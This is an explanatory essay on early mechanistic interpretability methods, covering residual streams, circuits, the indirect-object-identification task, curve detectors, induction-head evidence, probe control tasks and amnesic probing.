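# Evidence in Early Mechanistic Interpretability: Causal Mediation, Patching, Logit Attribution and Ablation

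## Transformers, circuits and a running example

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. The engineers end up with a system that works, but they don't know how it works. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare figuring this out to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a practical test of success, which is whether people can use what they know of a network's mechanism to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical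 goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They also distinguish mechanistic work, which aims to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, from much other interpretability work, which aims to explain why a model made one particular decision.

Between about 2020 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere assembled a small set of tools for this, most of them for transformers, the type of network behind OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and its successors. The claims they made with these tools are narrow. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) report in *Interpretability in the Wild* that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small "copy the names they attend to". (An attention head is a unit that moves information from one word's position to another's.) This claim specifies a part of the network, its input and its output, so an experiment could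 show that it is wrong. If one of these heads is redirected to a different name, it should now raise the score of that name. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the claim, however well the head's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) correlate with names.

### From text to logits

A transformer language model takes text and returns a score for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...". The prompt is 16 tokens long, and each name is a single token.

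The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, its embedding, and adds a second vector for the token's position. It now has a table with one row per token. The table is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each of them adds to the table twice:

x′ = x + (outputs of the layer's 12 attention heads)

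x″ = x′ + (output of the layer's MLP)

Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is already there. After the last layer, the row at any position is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, apart from some constant terms. A component is any part that a researcher can measure or change separately, such as a head or an MLP. A component in layer 9 can directly use the output of a component in layer 2, because that output is still in the sum unless something in between has added the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this to remove what earlier layers added.

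An attention head does two jobs, and it pays to keep them apart. From each row of the stream the head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. For a given position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, converts the results into weights A_ij. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and they say where the head looks. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, and an output matrix stretches the result back to 768 numbers for row i:

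head output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · (W_V x_j)

The matrices W_V and W_O are the same for every prompt and determine what the head moves from the positions it attends to. If a head at the final "to" attends almost entirely to "Mary", it adds a transformed copy of the "Mary" row to the "to" row. Whether that copy raises the score of "Mary" as the next word depends on W_V and W_O, so a plot of the attention pattern can't show it. By the middle layers, the "Mary" row contains a lot of information besides the word itself, because earlier components have written to it.

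An attention head's output can feed into the query, key or value of a head in a later layer, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes what information it moves from them. Anyone who traces a mechanism back through the network has to specify which of these inputs each connection uses.

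The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one row at a time. It expands the row into a hidden layer of neurons, four times as wide as the stream, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to 768 numbers. Only attention carries information between positions. Early work on language models covers MLPs much less than heads. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because they had had little success understanding them, and Wang and colleagues did not look inside MLPs when they searched for their circuit.

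The model applies layer normalisation before each attention step and each MLP, and once more after the last layer. This subtracts each row's mean, divides by the row's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the row itself. The final step multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction in the 768-dimensional space for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its direction with the normalised last row. It is the token's score as a possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. On the prompt above, " Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%.

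*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small. TransformerLens lists 80 million, which is close to the total without the embedding table. Papers name GPT-2 small's attention heads by layer and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

### Circuits

Most of this research looks for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. What counts as a node has changed over the years. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers that also set out what evidence such work should offer, took features as nodes and the weights between features in adjacent layers as edges. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and often just one neuron. In one example, a neuron that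 detects cars has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

Wang and colleagues kept the word "circuit" but used coarser nodes. Their nodes are terms in the forward pass, such as heads and embeddings, and their edges are the interactions between those terms. In practice, a node in their circuit is one head at one token position. In an image classifier, the edges are weights, which are fixed and can be read off directly. In a transformer, the residual stream links every component to every later one, and how much a head passes along depends on its attention pattern, which depends on the prompt. A circuit in a language model is therefore always defined relative to a set of prompts.

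Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options in use: whole heads and MLPs, separate nodes for a head's query, key and value, single neurons, or a separate copy of each node for every token position. The graph of GPT-2 small searched in the paper has 32,000 edges. The paper also distinguishes finding the subgraph from explaining what each node in it does, a distinction that the word "circuit" tends to blur. A list of important heads is a result of the search and does not explain what those heads do.

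We have little reason to treat any of these ways of dividing the model as the natural one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, so a description like "the head that copies names" may hold on the prompts under study but miss what the head does elsewhere. Some later work has returned to using directions as nodes. It finds them with sparse dictionary learning, a technique that rewrites activations as combinations of many rarely active directions. Sharkey and colleagues consider these directions imperfect too.

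### Indirect object identification

Most of the early literature uses the same small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). The subject occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2. END is the position of the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

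"Interpretability in the Wild" studies indirect object identification because it is a real piece of English grammar and a short rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The rule's success is no evidence that GPT-2 small follows it. Most of the paper investigates whether the model does, and the resulting explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads.

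They generated their prompts from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of these words is a single token, so positions line up across prompts. Each template comes in two orders. The indirect object comes before the subject in the ABBA order, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and after it in the BABA order. If the prompts used only one order, a model could do well by always repeating the first name, or always the second.

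The usual score on this task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S), both at END

The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token. Subtracting one name's log probability from the other's cancels that quantity, so the logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio P(IO)/P(S). In the TransformerLens prompt, " John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%, while " Mary" has a logit 2.74 higher and a probability of 70%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 15, which matches e to the power 2.74.

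In that ranking, " the" falls between the two names, with a logit of 15.38, and " them" and " his" come just below both names. The probability of "Mary" therefore depends on whether the model predicts a name, an article or a pronoun, as well as on which name it favours. The logit difference isolates the choice of name. It is also linear in the normalised final row, which makes it easy to divide among components. However, it does not change when an intervention lowers both names' logits equally, and Wang and colleagues also report the probability of the correct name.

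A single prompt is a poor guide because the logit difference varies widely between prompts. TransformerLens runs four sentence frames twice each, swapping the names' roles, and gets logit differences from 1.72 to 5.77, with an average of 3.55. When Dan and Sid go to the shops and Sid gives away an apple, the model favours "Dan" by 1.72; when Dan gives it away, the model favours "Sid" by 5.28. Some of that gap may come from how common the names are (GPT-2 small has a constant term that favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1). Some may come from word order, as in all four frames the logit difference is larger when the correct answer is the second name. These eight prompts cannot separate the two effects. Averaging over swapped pairs cancels a fixed preference for one name or position, which is why careful IOI datasets balance both.

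Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3% of cases, and the correct name's mean probability was 49%. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, which is a geometric mean because the averaging is done on logarithms. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on IOI is roughly 80%, presumably because there the correct name must have a higher logit than every other token.

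Researchers have kept using the IOI task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it a "standardized benchmark", and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it as a case study, with the 2022 head groups as its reference. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) runs it on three sizes of GPT-2 and on LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that Stanford researchers trained from different random seeds. IOI is useful for learning the methods because it is so familiar, but it is a poor test of how widely they apply. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of picking tasks like this one because they are simple to define and study, and they report that attempts on arbitrary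 behaviours have been less successful.

### The order of work

To study a circuit, researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts on which the model reliably shows it, and a score that measures how strongly it does so. For IOI, the prompts are the templates and the score is the logit difference. Researchers then search for candidate components with a method that takes little compute, such as calculating how much each head adds directly to the score. To test whether a candidate matters, they remove or replace its activation, run the model again and measure how far the score moves. Once they have found a few important heads, they trace connections, usually backwards from the logits, to find which earlier heads feed into these and whether they do so through queries, keys or values. They then test the explanation as a whole, usually by disabling everything outside the proposed circuit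 and comparing what is left with the full model. Their report should state which prompts, score and interventions the result rests on, and how much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

In practice, researchers repeat this process. Conmy and colleagues, who drew a similar workflow from several circuit papers, describe researchers repeating it with a slightly different dataset or a finer graph until they are satisfied with the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues add that papers rarely show this repetition and present only the final description, so readers seldom learn how many hypotheses failed.

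## What early circuits research asked of evidence

When Olah and colleagues published their essay on circuits in image classifiers in March 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell a good result from a bad one. The essay compares the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as science without a paradigm, where people disagree about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a fixed test that scores one interpretability method against another. Researchers from human-computer interaction leaned towards user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps the people who receive it. Olah and colleagues instead suggested borrowing from natural science, by investigating a network much as a biologist investigates an organism and making claims about it that an experiment could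 refute.

Olah and colleagues made claims about small circuits because hardly anything simple is reliably true of a whole network. A circuit in their sense often has fewer than a dozen features. Anyone who understands it should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights, and for a small enough circuit the prediction is a matter of mathematics. However, a claim about a dozen features explains little of what the model does overall. Olah and colleagues hoped, but did not demonstrate, that statements about a model's behaviour could, with enough effort, be broken down into statements about circuits.

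### Seven arguments about curves

In 2020 many researchers doubted that neurons track anything meaningful. A neuron that seems to detect dogs might really detect a fur texture common in pictures of dogs, and the two are hard to tell apart by looking at photographs. To address this, the group picked a modest case, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. These neurons appear to fire for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a longer article on the same neurons, explains that the group chose curves because they are only a small step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

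Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. One uses feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. For these neurons, the result is reliably a curve. Because the procedure adds things to the image only if they make the neuron fire more, this is evidence against the neuron responding to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. But the image shows only one thing that makes the neuron fire strongly, and it may not resemble any image the network processes in practice. The group therefore also collected ImageNet pictures. Those that make a neuron fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, while those that make it fire moderately tend to contain poorer curves or curves at a slightly different angle, so the neuron is unlikely to have a second common trigger.

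Photographs vary in too many ways at once to show which property matters, so another argument uses drawn curves of controlled orientation, curvature and background. Each neuron fires only for curves near its own orientation and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners, which rules out a general detector of edges or corners. The group also rotated pictures that excite one neuron. As the picture turns, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts, and together the family covers all 360 degrees. If each neuron responded to its own unrelated feature that happened to look curved, there would be no reason for the firing to move from one neuron to the next in this way.

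All of these tests are limited because nobody can show a neuron every possible image. The remaining three arguments use the weights. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, arranged so that it responds to a small curve running in the right direction at each point along the arc. It receives negative weights from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation. The incoming weights determine everything the neuron can respond to, so a large second trigger should show up in them, and Olah and colleagues saw none. They also saw many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they concede that a rare second trigger could remain.

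The curve detectors' outgoing weights connect them to neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which use the detectors as one would expect. This is evidence against the idea that the response to curves is a by-product that the rest of the network does not use.

An explanation can fit all of this evidence and still leave out something essential. To check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set every weight of a small network by hand, following their account of the algorithm without copying the trained values. They compared the result with InceptionV1 on synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations, and concluded that the handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones". That conclusion is about the shape of the responses and holds for clean drawn curves, but the handmade version is less robust to colour and texture. The experiment shows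 that the stated algorithm is enough to produce curve detection of this kind, though InceptionV1 may do more.

The seven arguments are not fully independent. The rotation test starts from the same kind of pictures as the argument from photographs, and the handmade network depends on the same reading of the weights as the argument from incoming connections. But they fail in different ways, which is the main reason to want several. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that any other trigger is rare or weak. This seems right, but it is a conclusion about particular neurons. Later work that decomposed InceptionV1's activations into directions found curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron study had missed, so the description of even the best-studied family in the network was incomplete.

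### What makes a neuron fire, and what it then does

Most of the evidence about curve detectors concerns their input. Feature visualisation is a causal experiment, but it changes the image and measures the neuron's own activation, so it would give the same result if every later layer ignored the neuron. The tests with pictures, drawn curves and rotations have the same limit. Only the argument from outgoing weights concerns what the neuron does for the rest of the network, and for that the researchers read the connections without altering them.

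Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars from their windows and wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Someone who labelled one of these neurons by the pictures that excite it most would probably write "dog" and miss its part in recognising cars. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

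To learn what a neuron does, researchers have to change it and watch what happens later in the network. In the essay, claims about circuits are falsifiable because they predict the effects of such changes, but it reports no weight-editing experiment. Its most elaborate example is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right, each inhibits the other, and a final set of neurons responds to both. The essay leaves the weight-editing test of this account to a future article. Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks does make the network misclassify animals that face right, as the account predicts. Later work on language models used interventions on internal components as its main evidence, for reasons that the theory of causal mediation makes precise.

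The essay also acknowledges that it has only anecdotal evidence for its claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, such as curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Earlier work had found correlated neurons across networks, but correlated neurons may detect different features. A fur-texture detector in one network could correlate with a dog detector in another. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic made this kind of disclosure about evidence a formal part of a paper.

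### Induction heads and graded evidence

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) rate their evidence for each claim separately. They study induction heads, a kind of attention head that Elhage and colleagues had found in two-layer transformers without MLPs. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the logit for "Dursley".

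For the experiments they needed a definition that anyone could apply to any model. An induction head is a head that does two things on a sequence of random tokens repeated once:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens).
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could pass for an induction head by attending to words that would plausibly come next, without matching a repeated sequence. In practice both properties are a matter of degree, so the researchers score heads on a continuum.

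The simplest induction head depends on a second head. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the row of the token after it. The induction head's keys read that information, so a query from the second "Mrs" matches the position whose previous token was "Mrs". This is an instance of K-composition and requires two layers, so a standard one-layer transformer cannot have induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-2 uses a different mechanism, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

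The broad claim of the paper is that heads like these account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The term has two common meanings. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, where a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model then does the next one. Olsson and colleagues use it for the general fact that models predict tokens better when they have more text to go on. Their in-context learning score compares the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over many texts. The formal definition subtracts the first from the second, which gives a negative number when context helps, but elsewhere the paper reverses the subtraction and quotes positive amounts. In the positive form:

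score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

After training, the score is about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), so the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, using geometric means.

The paper has six lines of evidence and sums them up by rating the strongest support for each part of the claim:

| Induction heads account for | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
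|---|---|---|---|
| some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Each cell gives both the strength of the evidence and its kind. The broad claim, about most in-context learning in large models, sits in the bottom right corner, and there the evidence is correlational. Behind it are separate ratings for each of the six arguments. For the claim about most in-context learning they are:

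| Argument | Small, attention only | Small with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and learning appear together in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A changed architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | no rating |
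| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | no rating | no rating | Plausibility |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | no rating | no rating |
| Large models resemble small ones | no rating | no rating | Analogy |

### From watching to removing

In models with more than one layer, induction heads form at the same time as the score rises. Both changes happen between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when the score goes from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stays. The loss curve also has a visible bump in this period, the only place in training where it is not convex. One-layer models show none of these changes. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better after the change at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which the text repeats several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because both earlier instances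 of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", which an induction head would predict again.

None of this shows that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may at that moment learn a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The heads and the improvement would then share a cause. The timing is also less exact for large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of their training.

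They then changed the architecture to see whether the improvement would follow. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the key at the position before:

new k_j = σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. With this change a head can match on the previous token without an earlier layer, so a single layer is enough for induction. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models might show it sooner. Both happened. If the timing were only a coincidence, there would be no reason to expect either result, so the experiment is more persuasive than co-occurrence alone.

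Changing the architecture still falls short of a test on an ordinary model. The modified networks have a new ability throughout training, and they might also use the previous token's key for other purposes. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but leave open whether larger models also rely on something else. They rate both kinds of evidence "medium" for small models. For large models, they rate evidence from the changed architecture below evidence from co-occurrence, because the change made less difference there.

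In the ablation experiments, the researchers removed one head at a time from a trained model, leaving the rest in place, and measured the in-context learning score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because, apart from a rescaling, the logits in these models are a sum of one term from each head and one from the current token's embedding. The embedding term depends only on that token, so anything the model learns from context must come through the heads.

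The sum no longer holds in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift an MLP's inputs and disrupt neurons that had nothing to do with in-context learning. An MLP that uses two heads may also work well enough with one, so removing either head makes that head look unimportant. For the same reason, removing one of several heads that do similar work can understate its importance. These problems are why the middle column has "medium".

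The study covers 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and more than 50,000 head ablations, all in the small models. The computation needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model, since a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. Every test used 10,000 examples at every snapshot. The researchers trained each model only once, and except in the experiments with a different dataset, the models saw the same texts in the same order. The 34 cases are therefore less independent than 34 separate studies would be.

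A few results did not fit the pattern. Ablating most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because a model that predicts worse without context has more to gain from it. In a six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others. The score also stays near 0.4 nats from tiny models to the largest, although larger models predict far better at every position. They gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't measure. A constant score therefore doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, and Olsson and colleagues say that their case is stronger for the moment of sudden improvement than for the end of training.

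The narrower claim, that these heads exist and work as described, soon had outside support. In comments published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two tokens as well as one added another 10%. This left about a quarter of the induction head's effect on loss unexplained, even in such simple models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that met the definition.

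### How the broad claim has fared

Later researchers had better ways to test large models, and some used "in-context learning" to mean something else. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted a head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

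Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But a typical function-vector head still scores higher on induction than about 90 to 95% of all heads, so a simple ablation can't separate their effects. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy sharply.

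They also tested the score from the 2022 paper, which they rename "token-loss difference". The order reversed on this measure, and in models above 345 million parameters removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with model size. The original claim was therefore better supported by its own measure than by few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had said which meaning of in-context learning they intended, but they had also hoped that their score would track few-shot learning on average. These ablations suggest that the two depend on different heads in larger models.

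Ablations at the end of training can't rule out that induction heads contributed more to few-shot accuracy early in training, a distinction the 2022 paper drew. In the seven Pythia models, a public series with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy starts to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, and many of them scored highly on induction earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, and they suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads.

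If induction heads drive in-context learning, giving a model more of them should improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this by mixing short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string again, or by its reverse as a control. All versions of a model trained with the same amount of compute. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but results on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained without the exercises. At that size, the model trained without them also had earlier and higher early peaks in induction scores, so the abstract's claim that the exercises reliably increase induction activity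 is too strong for the largest model.

Ablations in the same models suggest that induction heads matter. In the models not trained on copying exercises, removing the highest-scoring induction heads cut performance on the simple tasks by 14.6% to 22.6%, depending on model size. In the largest of these models the loss was 19.5%, compared with 4% from removing random heads. Models trained on copying exercises lost less, perhaps because other heads could perform the same function. The figures are noisy (removing random heads improved the smallest model not trained on copying by 17%), and Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablations. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, since some of the removed heads may have been both induction heads and function-vector heads.

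The evidence is better for the idea that induction heads do more than copy literally. Olsson and colleagues had rated this only as plausible, based on a few heads in their largest model. One of these attended to the matching word across English, French and German. Another sorted phrases such as "purple snake" by category, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, made sequences of random tokens in which the same token has different successors in different contexts, so copying from an arbitrary earlier occurrence would fail. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right context. Ablating all induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance and severely weakened the 3-billion-parameter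 model, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, the sequences consist of repeated random tokens, which researchers also use to identify induction heads, so the size of the effect is little evidence of how much ordinary few-shot tasks depend on these heads.

On present evidence, induction heads exist, they help models use earlier text, and some of them match more than literal repeats. The claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models remains unproven by the 2022 paper's own standard and looks wrong for few-shot learning. Later citations have nonetheless dropped the paper's hedges. For example, *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) cites it for the statement that induction circuits "underwrite much of emergent in-context learning", without mentioning model size or correlational evidence.

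### True claims and useful ones

Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field too often asked whether a method was useful and too seldom whether its findings were true. There is a stronger case for asking about usefulness than this complaint suggests. The people who proposed the curve-detector account also chose the tests and decided when it had passed. Researchers proposing an account do not control the result of a practical task, and outsiders can use that result to compare an interpretability method with a simpler alternative. Practical tasks also guard against researchers collecting true statements about tiny subgraphs that never combine into anything larger. Sharkey and colleagues propose a practical test of this kind for the field's success.

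The copying exercises raised induction scores in the two smaller models, but the extra induction activity did little for few-shot performance. Without the few-shot test, the intervention would have looked like a success. Sabry and Belz argue that researchers should judge interventions of this kind by whether the model comes to depend on the mechanism. A practical failure can still be hard to interpret. The exercises replaced ordinary text, and the models that received them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size. Poor few-shot results could mean that induction heads matter little, or that the models had read less English. Researchers needed ablations to learn that the untreated models relied more on their induction heads.

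Olah and colleagues use the history of the microscope to argue for patience. By their account, it languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made it a scientific instrument. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects quick applications, but successes are easy to pick in hindsight, and many instruments that languished were not very good.

An intervention can also work without showing which explanation of it is true. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the sum into prompts with shuffled answers. In most of their models, this restored most of the lost accuracy. The result is useful for steering models and is good evidence that the heads carry information about the task. But it fits two accounts of these heads. Induction heads may be an early version of them, or function-vector heads may combine induction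 with some further mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt use ablations and training histories to choose between the two.

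## Why interventions outweigh correlations: causal mediation analysis

Before circuits research reached language models, researchers mostly studied the models' internals with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's activations on that text. An accurate probe suggests that the activations contain information about the property. It doesn't show that the network uses this information, because the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

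### What an accurate probe shows

Even the claim that a representation contains the information needs checking, because a probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for this problem in ELMo, an English language model built from recurrent networks. The real task was to give each word in a collection of newspaper text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so if "run" drew the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition everywhere. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

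| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe predicts meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo has learned. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

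Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

Researchers still use this control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. It also has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could be responsible for success on random tags,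 which looks doubtful because the tags depend on the word and the activations identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so that memorising worsens a probe's score. These methods improve the evidence that information is present, but they don't test whether the network uses it.

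### Removing what the probe finds

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about it from the activations and observing how the model's predictions change. The study used BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words from the context on both sides. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then projects the activations so that this classifier no longer works. It repeats this with a new classifier each time, until none is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a property can still be recoverable after any single direction is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes a related point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

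Deleting part of a vector can do damage whatever it contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows results for BERT's final layer on unmasked text, where the model gets about 94% of words right before any removal. (This is easy, because the word is in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
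|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

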